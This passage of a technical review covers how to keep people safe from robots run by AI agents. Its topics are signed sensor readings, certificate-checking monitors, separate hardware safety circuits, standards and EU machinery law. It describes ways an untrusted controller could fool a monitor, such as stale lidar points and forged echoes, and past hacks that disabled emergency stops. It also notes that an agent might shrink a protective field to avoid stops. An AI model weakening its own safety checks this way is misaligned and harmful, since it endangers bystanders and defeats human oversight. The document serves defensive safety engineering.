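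A signed timestamp lets the monitor detect old readings if the sensor's and monitor's clocks agree. The monitor rejects readings older than a set limit and increases the separation distance to allow for the remaining delay. It can also send the sensor a random number and accept only a reading whose authentication code covers that number. If the sensor measures after it receives the number, the reading can't be older than the request, even if the clocks disagree.

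### From phones to protected execution areas

Much of the early research on trusted sensors concerned phones, whose owners may have reason to falsify their location or alter a photograph. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (Saroiu and Wolman, 2010) presented two designs based on the *trusted platform module*, a chip that stores keys and signs data. In the first, the owner's applications run in a separate virtual machine, and a small privileged system reads the sensors and has the chip sign the results. In the second, the sensor contains its own signing chip. The first design is cheaper to add to an existing phone but requires trusting more software.

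*Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, 2012) describes a prototype whose signed statement also covered the sensor's settings and the code that read it. On a robot, this would let a monitor detect whether someone had shrunk a scanner's protective field.

Later designs put the sensor software in a *protected execution area*, a part of the processor's memory that even the main operating system should not be able to read or change. The area can prove to another program which code it contains. *Cerisier* (2026) gives a mathematical proof for a small example of this design. One protected program has exclusive access to a sensor, a second one processes the value, and the receiver has a guarantee that the result comes from a real reading. The "sensor" in the proof is a memory address that holds the number 21, so the proof covers the path of the data but not its measurement.

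Protected areas in real products have had flaws. A bug in Qualcomm's version let one trusted application read data from a connection that another had opened. On some NXP chips, insecure settings let ordinary software bypass the memory protection. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) cites both flaws to argue for moving the protection out of software.

### SensorGuard-RV

Noori and Shepherd's design protects a reading from the sensor's connection until it reaches the processor. It works in five steps.

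1. Trusted start-up software sets the sensor's range and sampling rate.
2. The software then gives a small dedicated circuit sole control of the sensor until the next reset. Other software can still request a reading, but it cannot change the settings or see the raw data.
3. The circuit reads the sensor, encrypts the sample and adds an authentication code, using a key that no software can read. The code also depends on a counter and on a random number that the hardware draws at the handover.
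4. Ordinary software copies the encrypted packet through ordinary memory.
5. A new processor instruction checks the code and the counter, and releases the sample only if both are acceptable.

Packets from before a reset fail because the random number has changed. This protects the data on the part of its path before ROS 2 secures it, where Shen and colleagues falsified readings, as long as the program that finally uses the reading is trustworthy.

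The prototype runs on a programmable chip with an accelerometer. Sensor data reach the processor in about 52 microseconds, including 0.3 microseconds for encryption and checking. The prototype handled 19,015 samples per second, 5.3% more than a conventional unprotected system, because its dedicated circuit reads the sensor more efficiently than software does. However, it needs 2.6 times as many logic units as the unprotected system, and its estimated power use is 368 milliwatts, up from 118. That is negligible compared with the power a robot's motors use, but it might matter for a small battery-powered sensor.

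When the authentication check fails, the instruction returns zero and indicates the failure in a separate status flag. A genuine reading can also be zero, so the receiving program has to check the flag. If a developer adapted the design for a presence signal in which zero meant "nobody", a program that didn't check the flag would take every forged packet to mean that the room was empty.

The prototype is far too slow for a camera. It handles four bytes at a time, so a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels would take about four seconds, mostly because of the slow sensor connection. The counter counts requests, not new measurements. Because the accelerometer updates only 100 times a second, about 190 consecutive packets at full speed could contain the same measurement, even though each has a valid new number. Noori and Shepherd leave a limit on the age of a reading to future work, and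 they exclude physical attacks on the sensor and changes to whatever it measures.

Even when a picture is perfectly protected, some program has to work out whether it contains a person. If the monitor relies on the answer, that program becomes part of the trusted base. For a camera, the program is usually a neural network that nobody can fully verify.

### Certified Control

In *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), researchers at MIT and their partners proposed a way to keep such software out of the trusted base. They write that a monitor for a self-driving car should be simple enough to verify, catch real dangers, and avoid braking unnecessarily. They argue that a monitor that interprets the sensor data itself can't meet all three requirements.

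A lidar detects snow as many small objects close to the car. A monitor that brakes whenever 10% of the lidar points are close would brake for snow and might still miss a motorcycle, which can block less than 10% of the view. A threshold of 90% would miss even more obstacles. Software that distinguishes snow from obstacles solves the problem but is too complex to verify.

Certified Control makes the untrusted controller, which corresponds to the agent on a robot, find the evidence. To move ahead, the controller must send the monitor a *certificate* containing the proposed action and signed sensor readings that show the action is safe. The controller may select the readings by any method, including a neural network. The monitor only checks whether they are sufficient, which is much easier than finding them.

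A lidar point is good evidence of clear space because the laser pulse had to travel to the point and back. Barring reflections and forged echoes, nothing solid stood in between. Enough points, spread closely across a path, show that the path is clear.

The arrangement also reverses the burden of proof in Safe Hands, where the robot may move at full speed unless a signal reports a person. Here the robot may move only if the controller can show that the space is empty, so missing data lead to a refusal.

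### The four checks

The monitor accepts a certificate only if its points pass four checks.

- *Authenticity:* the sensor signed every point recently.
- *Distance:* every point is at least as far away as the distance $D$ that the vehicle needs to stop.
- *Spread:* the points reach from one edge of the path to the other, and from bottom to top.
- *Density:* the gaps between neighbouring points are small.

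To compare gaps between points at different distances, the monitor projects all points onto an upright plane at distance $D$. A point at forward distance $x$ and sideways position $y$ lands at $y' = yD/x$. If $L$ and $R$ are the left and right edges of the path, each row of $n$ points, sorted from left to right, must meet these conditions:

$$x_i \ge D, \qquad y'_1 \le L, \qquad y'_n \ge R, \qquad y'_{i+1} - y'_i \le \delta$$

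The last condition limits each gap to $\delta$, so any strip of the path wider than $\delta$ contains at least one point. A similar limit applies to the vertical distance between rows.

Suppose $D$ is 1.21 m, $\delta$ is 2 cm, and a person half a metre wide stands in the path 1 m away. The laser beams that hit the person return points at about 1 m. If the controller includes any of these points, the certificate fails the distance check. If it invents points behind the person, those points have no valid signature. If it leaves out all the points on the person, it leaves a gap 60 cm wide on the plane, and the certificate fails the density check. When the person stands at the edge of the path, the missing points make the certificate fail the spread check instead. The controller therefore can't hide the person, whether it is malicious or has mistaken them for snow.

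Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the lidar checks, and used an automated prover to confirm the argument about gaps for rows of fewer than 100 points. Their certificate includes $D$ and $\delta$. In a real system, the monitor has to set these values itself, because an untrusted controller could otherwise supply values that allow any gap.

### The 2020 prototype

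Richmond tested the lidar checks on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, and none of the tests involved a person. When the controller filtered out paper confetti, which represented snow, enough points remained to show that the path was clear, and the monitor let the car continue. Richmond then made the controller filter too aggressively, so that it also removed plastic cables that represented fallen branches. The monitor detected the resulting gap in the points and did not let the car continue.

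The monitor had 82 lines of code and the controller 2,231, including libraries. A year later, Jackson and colleagues reported 32 lines for the monitor and 2,162 for the controller, after moving the sorting of points to the controller. The controller reduced each scan of more than 25,000 points to a certificate of about 70 points, which the monitor checked in 0.586 ms. The lidar produced a new scan every 50 ms.

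The car did not check signatures. Richmond measured them separately, in a simulation on a 2017 laptop. The last column below extrapolates the measured signing times to a full scan.

| Method | Sign 100 points (ms) | Sign and verify 100 points (ms) | Sign 25,000 points (s), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash with a shared key | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Ed25519, a fast public-key method | 5.6 | 18.1 | 1.4 |
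| DSS, an older US government standard | 296.9 | 805.5 | 74 |
| RSA | 501.8 | 506.1 | 125 |

Richmond concludes that the shared-key hash and Ed25519 are fast enough, since both handle 100 points well within 50 ms. They are fast enough for the monitor, which receives only the selected points. But the sensor has to sign every point, because it signs them before the controller selects any. On this laptop, signing them all with even the fastest method would take three times as long as the scan.

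Dedicated hardware could close the gap. The encryption circuit in SensorGuard-RV takes 0.15 microseconds per four-byte sample, so 25,000 samples would take about 4 ms. Lidar points would take longer because each needs more than four bytes. Signing whole packets, as Hesai's lidar does, would need only about 100 codes per scan. But the monitor can't check part of a packet, so the controller's certificate would have to include the whole packet for each point it used. A certificate of 70 points could grow from 3 kilobytes to about 60.

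### Would it protect people?

Richmond gives one possible setting for the largest gap between points. It rules out obstacles 90 cm wide at 96 m, the distance a car needs to stop from 70 mph. She notes that this would rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. With the same angle between points, the guarantee covers a person 50 cm wide only up to about 53 m, roughly the stopping distance from 50 mph.

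An obstacle must also be tall enough to reach at least one row of points. The lidar on the test car has 16 rows, 2° apart. The table gives the greatest distance at which the checks are certain to reveal a person or a forearm, calculated from the published gap and the row spacing.

| In the path | Width × height (m) | Limit from width (m) | Limit from height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing | 0.5 × 1.7 | 53 | 49 |
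| Person lying across the path | 1.7 × 0.25 | 181 | 7 |
| Forearm held upright | 0.08 × 0.4 | 9 | 11 |
| Forearm held level | 0.4 × 0.08 | 43 | 2 |

The smaller limit in each row is the one that applies. For a fast car, the guarantee doesn't cover a person lying on the road, which is a serious gap. The guarantee is much better for a slow robot, because at 1.21 m the rows of points are only 4 cm apart and the points within a row are about 1 cm apart. Slanted objects remain a problem at any distance. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a thin, leaning object can pass between the points of a valid certificate, as a broom handle or a finger close to the robot might.

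The checks should work well for people in dark clothes, who can leave holes in a lidar image. The person's body still blocks the beams, so the controller has no points from behind it, and the monitor prevents the robot from moving into the hole. But the monitor also does this when an open door or a black machine causes the hole, so the robot would stop more often in rooms with few reflecting surfaces.

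A robot that people can approach from any side needs a much larger certificate than a car that only drives forward. Covering a full circle takes about 10,700 points with the published gap and 16 rows. At the speeds Richmond measured, verifying them would take 76 ms with the shared-key hash and 1.3 seconds with Ed25519. Allowing gaps of 4 cm at 1.21 m would reduce the certificate to about 3,000 points and the hash verification time to 22 ms.

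The certificate also shows only that the path was clear when the lidar measured it. Someone beside the path can step into it a moment later. In the earlier example, a person walks 0.64 m before the robot stops, so the certificate would have to cover that much extra space on each side.

### Old points and false echoes

Each signed point includes its own timestamp, and the monitor has to check every one. If it accepted points up to 0.2 seconds old, a controller could combine points from about four scans. The controller could then use points from before someone stepped into the path to fill the gap around them just after they arrived. Richmond considers a fairly loose limit acceptable because a car's surroundings seldom change quickly. The area close to a robot does change quickly, so the required distance has to allow for the permitted age of the points, as it does for other delays.

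Richmond's design does not cover physical deception such as reflective surfaces on the road, so a mirror can still produce a signed point that seems to lie behind a person. The laser removal attack by Cao and colleagues leaves an empty sector, which would fail the density check. But if an attacker used a laser to create false echoes that seem to come from behind the person, they would pass all four checks, because the lidar signs them like any others.

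### What happened to the idea

According to MIT CSAIL, Toyota partly funded the project, and the researchers filed a patent and later tested the lidar monitor in a driving simulator. No robot or car on sale seems to use such certificates.

The clearest successor is a German research project on self-driving trains. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) had a neural network find signs in pictures and pass each picture, with the sign's type and position, to a monitor. The monitor used simple image processing to check for the two half-circles that make up these signs. With the largest of three networks, the monitor cut false detections from 5,944 to zero, but it also cut correct detections from 22,728 to 20,460, out of 43,638 signs. Each check took 0.7 ms. The monitor can't recover signs that the network misses, and the design does not include digitally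 signed pictures.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a train in a shunting yard, with 500 runs per set-up. The checker again rejected every false detection. But when the train also had a map of where signals stood, only 63.0% of runs were safe with the checker, compared with 82.8% without it. The checker sometimes rejected a real stop signal, and the train could then run past it.

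The MIT lidar monitor avoids this problem because it requires evidence to let the vehicle move, so a wrong rejection makes the vehicle stop. The railway checker requires evidence for a sign, even one that means the train must stop. A robot developer who required proof of each detected person would make the same mistake, since every wrong rejection would discard a correct detection. The safer version is hard to build with a camera because a picture can contain good evidence that a person is there, but no simple check can show that it contains nobody.

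*Perception Simplex* (2022) gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector, simple enough to verify, which is an approach that Jackson and colleagues at MIT rejected. The detector checks only whether obstacles are present, and the safety layer takes over from the main driving software when that software misses one that the car might hit. Jackson's group objects that a simple detector makes the car brake too often or too late, which is dangerous on a motorway. This matters less for a slow robot indoors, where needless stops do little harm and a detector that reacts to any object may be good enough.

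## Safety circuits that run separately from the agent

Signatures and certificates protect data that pass through untrusted programs. Factories usually avoid such programs by running a separate circuit from the sensor to the motors' power supply. This circuit bypasses the agent's computer, so it can stop the machine even if the agent misreads the scene, follows a planted instruction or crashes.

### From the scanner to the motors

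A typical circuit has four parts.

1. A safety laser scanner or safety camera watches the area around the machine. Its two outputs carry a voltage as long as the area is clear. The sensor switches both off when it detects an object or finds a fault in itself.
2. A protected link carries this signal. It may be just two wires, or it may be a network that uses a safety protocol, which adds a checksum, a sequence number and a time limit to each message.
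3. A safety controller combines the signal with those from emergency stop buttons and door switches. It runs a short fixed program, usually on two processors that compare their results.
4. Two switches in series cut the power to the motors. If the contacts of one weld together, the other still opens, and the controller refuses to restart the machine until somebody has repaired the fault.

The circuit fails closed, meaning the machine can move only while every part keeps sending a "clear" signal. A cut cable, a failed scanner or a late message therefore stops the machine.

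The agent sends its commands to the ordinary robot controller, and they have no effect while the motors have no power. The same arrangement can enforce a speed limit. Safety-rated electronics measure how fast the joints or wheels are turning, without using the agent's report of the speed, and cut the power if the speed is too high while someone is in the slow zone.

Safety protocols mainly guard against accidental errors. Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit uses one called FSoE, which the US company says carries emergency stop signals and sensor feedback. The checksums in these protocols usually don't use a secret key, so the link must also either run on a network that the agent cannot reach or use the kind of cryptographic code that signed readings carry.

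A *category 0* stop cuts a machine's power immediately. A *category 1* stop keeps the motors powered while they brake, then cuts the power. A *category 2* stop leaves the power on after the machine stops. A robot arm can usually use any of the three, because brakes hold its joints when the power goes off.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849, the main standard for safety controls on machinery, grades a safety function by how often its equipment fails dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it can leave the function unable to act when somebody needs it.

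| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures for one machine running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Level d is common for functions that protect people from industrial robots. A fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously at that level would have roughly one to nine dangerous failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in danger before the fault is detected.

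Engineers reach these rates with ordinary parts by using two channels, either of which can stop the machine, and by testing both while the machine runs. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, so that its failure rate $\lambda$ is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A rough estimate for the pair is

$$\text{rate} \approx \beta\lambda + \big[(1-c)\lambda\big]^2\,T$$

where $T$ is the service life, $c$ is the share of dangerous faults that the self-tests find in time, and $\beta$ is the share of faults that disable both channels together, such as overheating in a shared cabinet.

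Over 20 years, two channels with no self-tests and no shared faults have a combined failure rate of about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Self-tests that find 90% of the faults cut this a hundredfold, to 9 × 10⁻⁹. But if just 2% of faults disable both channels, the rate rises to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, mostly because of those shared faults. A second channel therefore adds little protection if it tends to fail for the same reasons as the first. ISO 13849 has its own, more cautious tables for this calculation.

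The calculation covers only parts that stop working as specified. It excludes design errors and software bugs, which the standard addresses through rules for development and testing. It also excludes cases where the sensor was never able to detect the person. For example, if a scanner must detect clothes that reflect at least 1.8% of its light, missing someone whose clothes reflect less does not count as a failure.

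Such misses can be far more frequent than equipment faults. Suppose ten people an hour approach a robot and its camera software misses one approach in a thousand. The safety function then fails to respond once every 100 hours, or 10⁻² times per hour. That is 10,000 times the upper limit for level d, even if every component works perfectly. To meet that limit, the software could miss only one approach in ten million, and demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million test approaches without a miss. "Performance level d" in a product description therefore does not measure how many people the product detects.

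### Standards for detection capability

Separate standards cover what a sensor can detect, including the IEC 61496 series for light curtains, laser scanners and some cameras. The manufacturer states a *detection capability*, such as a cylinder 70 mm across, and testers check that the device responds to a test object of that size anywhere in the protective field. They repeat this under disturbances such as bright light and changes in supply voltage. For scanners, the test object is also dark, which is where the 1.8% figure comes from.

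The test object stands in for a leg or a hand, which works because a scanner reacts to any object that is large enough. The guarantee covers only people who are at least as detectable as the test object.

The series also covers cameras that watch a known pattern, for instance on the floor, and stop the machine if any part of it disappears from view. Seeing the whole pattern shows that nothing opaque stands between it and the camera, whereas an ordinary picture can seldom prove that a room is empty. Darkness also hides the pattern, so poor light stops the machine. A neural network that detects people in ordinary scenes could instead miss someone in poor light and let the machine keep running.

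IEC TS 62998, a technical specification from 2019, deals with sensors and combinations of sensors that the older series does not fully cover. A manufacturer following it defines which people and objects the system should detect, in what surroundings (including rain, fog and changing light), and how dependably it detects them there. A sensor can also output confidence information with each measurement, which a monitor could use to set the error bound in a separation rule.

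This approach is more useful for AI agents because it covers the quality of detection as well as the reliability of the electronics. But the specification does not include the evidence a developer needs. One who uses a neural network still needs tests in poor light, which are mostly lacking for indoor robots.

### Robots that move and balance

A scanner beside a fixed arm monitors a floor area that an engineer marked out during installation. On a mobile robot, the scanner and its protective field move with the robot, and the field has to grow with speed. A vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 1.1 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, but only 0.13 m from 0.5 m/s. The safety controller therefore switches between preset fields according to the measured wheel speed. The agent doesn't choose the field, because it could pick the short one while driving fast.

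A long field also touches the shelves at every turn in narrow aisles and stops the vehicle. A scanner near the floor detects legs but not an arm that reaches out from a shelf, which matters more when the robot has arms at chest height.

On a walking robot, the scan plane is unsteady. If a scanner 30 cm above the floor tilts forward by 5°, its beam hits the floor after 3.4 m. The scanner then reports the floor as an object, and the robot stops. Cameras or 3D lidar avoid this problem but need software that distinguishes between the floor, the robot's own limbs and people.

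In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, then at Agility, points out that mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, while a humanoid has to touch things to do its job. Its safety function must let it grip a box and still stop for the person holding the other side.

The industrial circuit's last step is to cut the power, which makes a balancing robot fall. Digit 5, the newest version, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. In the earlier separation example, the robot had to start braking while the person was still 1.21 m away. A humanoid this tall could brake in time and then fall on them.

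Agility had already given an earlier Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This makes the safety circuit harder to separate from the agent. A fixed arm needs no software from the agent's side to become safe, because the circuit cuts its power. A humanoid has to keep balancing until it reaches a stable position, so the balance software, its sensors and the motors all become part of the trusted base.

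### How separate the current designs are

On June 22, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, hardware and software for building safety functions on the same computer that runs a robot's AI. The computer, IGX Thor, contains a safety processor that, according to NVIDIA, has its own power, clocks and connections and is physically isolated from the main part of the chip. In one version of the software, AI applications also run in a different virtual machine from the safety functions.

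The sensor link authenticates devices and encrypts their data, and it uses a safety protocol to catch transmission errors. Signed readings and safety protocols usually provide these protections separately. NVIDIA rates the protocol for SIL 2, a grade in another functional safety standard, IEC 61508. SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as performance level d. NVIDIA calls the safety processor "SIL 3 capable", meaning that it could be part of a system with the next higher grade, but including the processor doesn't by itself give a robot that grade.

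The isolation also has a limit. The safety processor is small, and finding people in camera images takes the large processors that NVIDIA advertises for AI. The detection network therefore probably runs on the main part of the chip while the safety processor monitors it. This monitoring can detect a crash or a late result, but not a result that arrives on time and misses a person.

Halos was in early access when NVIDIA announced it, and the certification body TÜV Rheinland was inspecting its main components for certification readiness. NVIDIA also runs a laboratory, accredited by the US accreditation body ANAB, that prepares customers' products for certification. Because the laboratory belongs to the supplier, its work does not replace the outside certification that must still follow.

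Agility is the first company to use parts of Halos, and it uses them in Digit's system for detecting people. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that an earlier Digit already had a safety controller for functions at performance level d. Agility presented Digit 5 in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's announcement, which promises a robot that continuously watches for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. TechAU reports that a separate safety controller triggers these responses when someone comes too close.

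Agility has disclosed little about the detection. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, mentions several types of vision-based sensor but declines to name them. He also describes the Nvidia computer as part of a safety case that the company is still building. Agility has not published a miss rate, either overall or for dim light or reflective clothing. It expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to sell the robot generally by the end of that year.

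NVIDIA and Agility plan to check Digit's software and AI components against several documents before certification, including ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI. That document is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements that a detector could pass or fail. This makes it harder for any company to certify a neural network as a person detector, however good the network is.

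A cheaper approach uses two complete small computers. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which each computer processes camera images, determines whether a person is too close and sends its own safety output. Each also checks the other's supply voltage and checks for a regular signal that the other is still running. A language model helps write the safety rule in advance, but ordinary code applies it.

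Over 10,000 processing cycles, the prototype took 35 to 40 ms on average from image to decision, and never more than 58 ms. That is only about six minutes of operation, so longer delays could well occur over months of use. If a cycle exceeds its time limit, the program triggers an emergency stop.

In the fault tests, one computer detected a frozen AI processor in 2 ms and a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms. It took 2 seconds to detect a camera fault, because the developers had chosen that threshold to avoid false triggers. A walking person covers 3.2 m in that time. The second computer keeps monitoring during this delay and during the 40 seconds that the first needs to restart after a severe fault, but the robot has only one channel during the restart.

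The rule that came out of the language model is also too weak. It requires the distance $d$ to a person to satisfy

$$d \ge v_{\max}\,T_{\text{stop}} + 1.5\,d_{\text{brake}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the greatest speed at which robot and person approach each other, $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the delay from image to decision, and $d_{\text{brake}}$ is the robot's braking distance. With the speeds and braking distance of the earlier example and a delay of 58 ms, this comes to 0.38 m. But the robot in that example takes 0.3 s to brake, during which a person walks 0.48 m. The rule leaves that walk out, whereas the ISO separation formula includes it and gives about 1.1 m. Huang and colleagues write that engineers have to verify what the model produces, and this is the kind of error they would need to catch.

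The system is designed to reach performance level d, but the paper doesn't claim certification or report a rate of missed people. The two computers have the same design, so if they also run the same detection network on similar views, both will tend to miss the same person.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) focuses on proving that a stop function is correct. The robot, a small four-wheeled vehicle for inspecting nuclear sites, navigates with unverified software. A second, very short program stops it when the lidar measures an obstacle within 5 cm. An automated checker explored every possible run of that program and confirmed that whenever it registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped.

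Benjumea and colleagues proved the logic of the stopping program correct on a simplified model. The proof shows that the program eventually records a stop, but it sets no time limit, and at 1 m/s a robot covers 5 cm in a twentieth of a second. It also covers only the program's record, not whether the wheels have stopped. The stop is a zero-speed command that another program passes to the robot, so the motors keep their power. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time they put an obstacle in its path or moved one there.

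The architecture calls for two independent systems, but in the prototype they shared the lidar, the computer and the vehicle. If the lidar had missed someone, both systems would have relied on the same faulty data. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and want separate processors and redundant sensors in a final version. They also note that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe.

*Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) describes a robot with its language model on one side of a one-way link and a rule checker on the other. The model's commands cross the link, and the checker passes them to the motors, amends them or silently drops them. The checker never receives the user's prompt, so the prompt's wording cannot influence it directly. The Princeton researchers borrowed an idea from nuclear arms control, where inspectors and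 hosts each supply part of a measuring device so that neither has to trust the other.

If the checker is uncertain, it can order a physical test. In a demonstration with Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, the user asks for a metal cube, which may be aluminium or uranium, to be put in a shipping container. The test equipment includes a scale and a Geiger counter. The same principle is good for a presence signal, because the checker gathers its own evidence instead of accepting a description.

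The link in this design runs only from the agent to the checker, so the agent gets no feedback it could use to learn the checker's weak points. Harmful commands can still reach the checker, which has to examine them. For a rule about bystanders, the checker would also need its own sensors on its side of the link. The Glaser team designed the box mainly to guard against people who want to misuse a robot, and it is still a concept with an early prototype.

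### Changing the safety settings

A safety circuit can be electrically separate from the agent and still depend on settings that somebody can change over a network. Engineers need to draw protective fields and load programs into the safety controller, often from an ordinary computer.

In 2017, researchers at the security firm IOActive demonstrated the risk on collaborative robot arms, which work beside people without a fence. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that they combined several flaws in a Universal Robots arm to change its safety settings remotely and disable its emergency functions. Universal Robots had not fixed the flaws when the article appeared. Rethink Robotics, whose arms they had also examined, had fixed its own flaws that February.

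A flaw catalogued in 2020 affected mobile robots from the Danish company MiR. Their safety controller still had its supplier's default password, which was printed in manuals. A recording, vmayoral's *CVE-2020-10276*, shows that an intruder could load a changed program and switch off the emergency stop for nearby objects. The robot's navigation still steered it around obstacles, so staff had little reason to suspect anything. Giving every robot a different password prevents intruders from getting in this way. Regularly testing the stop by suddenly placing an object in the protective field would reveal a disabled function, whatever the cause.

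People carried out these attacks, but an agent may be better placed than an outsider to do the same. It often runs on a computer inside the robot, on the same network as the safety controller, and it can read manuals. It might shrink a protective field without intending harm, because a smaller field, like a higher detection threshold, reduces needless stops.

Developers can prevent this by leaving no network route from the agent to the configuration port, or by requiring someone to turn a key on the machine before it accepts new settings. Many safety controllers also calculate a checksum of their configuration. An inspector can record the checksum when the machine enters service and compare it later, although a controller running a malicious program might display the old value. New connections need the same care. For example, TecnoAndroid reports that Agility's fleet software can communicate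 with customers' existing safety systems, which is convenient but adds another path to them.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

### Machinery law and robot standards

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will make this kind of protection a legal duty for new machines from January 20, 2027. (The original text said January 14, but a correction listed by IBF Solutions moved the date.) According to Nemko Digital's summary, *EU Machinery Regulation*, section 1.1.9 of the safety requirements, "protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate changes, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention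 in its software or configuration.

A default password on a safety controller would be hard to justify under that section. The record of interventions could matter even more with agents, because it would show even changes that an agent had permission to make. The law leaves the technical details to standards, and the standard for that section, prEN 50742, is still in development.

The Regulation also covers autonomous mobile machinery. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. The supervisor, who must be a person, may only stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate while remote supervision is inactive. The text does not mention language models on distant servers, but a robot that depended on one to notice people would have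 trouble meeting the requirement that its own control system perform the safety functions.

The EU's AI Act would have added duties for AI that protects workers, such as rules on training data. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that on June 29, 2026, EU governments approved changes that postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products to August 2, 2028. The same package took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

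Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the resulting gap with the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. The concern is fair, but the gap is only partial, because the Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this covers a person detector whose training ended before it was sold.

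The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. Manufacturers and integrators have to consider who could gain access to the safety functions and prevent unauthorised changes. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it does not cover the hazards specific to walking robots.

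Existing standards do not cover balancing robots in factories. According to a proposal published by BSI for a new standard, the driverless truck standard excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industry. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, regardless of how many legs or wheels they have. A separate ISO working draft covers industrial mobile robots that stay upright without active control.

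In mid-2026, ISO listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft under consultation. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it in May 2028. European standards bodies began a parallel project to adopt it in January 2026, which DIN lists as prEN ISO 25785-1.

If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will be on general sale about five months before the standard for robots like it exists. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the company is helping to write that standard and leads some of the work. Few others have as much experience with humanoids at work, but Agility also has an interest in requirements that its own design can meet. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so home robots will have to wait longer for a standard. It also excludes robots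 that a human operator steers the whole time, so the same humanoid could be covered when an agent controls it but not under constant remote control.

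## What the rule should do when the sensors cannot tell

A safety circuit stops the machine when a cable breaks or a scanner detects an internal fault, but an ordinary camera in a dark room may show no fault. It delivers pictures on time, the detector finds nobody in them, and the software treats "no person detected" as "no person present". The chance that someone is there anyway depends on how often the detector misses people and how likely it was, before the detector ran, that someone was there.

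### What a negative reading is worth

Let $p$ be the chance that someone is near before the sensor reports, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. After a negative reading, the chance is

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{nobody detected}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The table uses illustrative values, a 5% chance that someone is there and a 1% false alarm rate.

| Miss rate | Chance that someone is there after a negative reading | As a frequency |
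|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 5% | 0.27% | 1 in 380 |
| 30% | 1.6% | 1 in 64 |
| 99% | 5% | 1 in 20 |

The last row could describe a camera with a capped lens that occasionally raises a false alarm. Its negative reading leaves the chance that somebody is nearby at 5%, where it started. A miss rate of 30% is plausible for a camera at night. If a robot made 1,000 movements, each after a negative reading from such a camera, it would make about 16 of them with somebody nearby.

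The chance that someone is present before the sensor takes a reading matters as much as the sensor itself. At a packing station where someone is present half the time, the detector with a 30% miss rate leaves a 23% chance that someone is there after a negative reading. In a locked aisle where the starting chance is 0.1%, it leaves a 0.03% chance. A door switch can therefore be as useful as a better camera. Repeating the reading helps less than it seems to, because a detector that misses someone once tends to miss them again.

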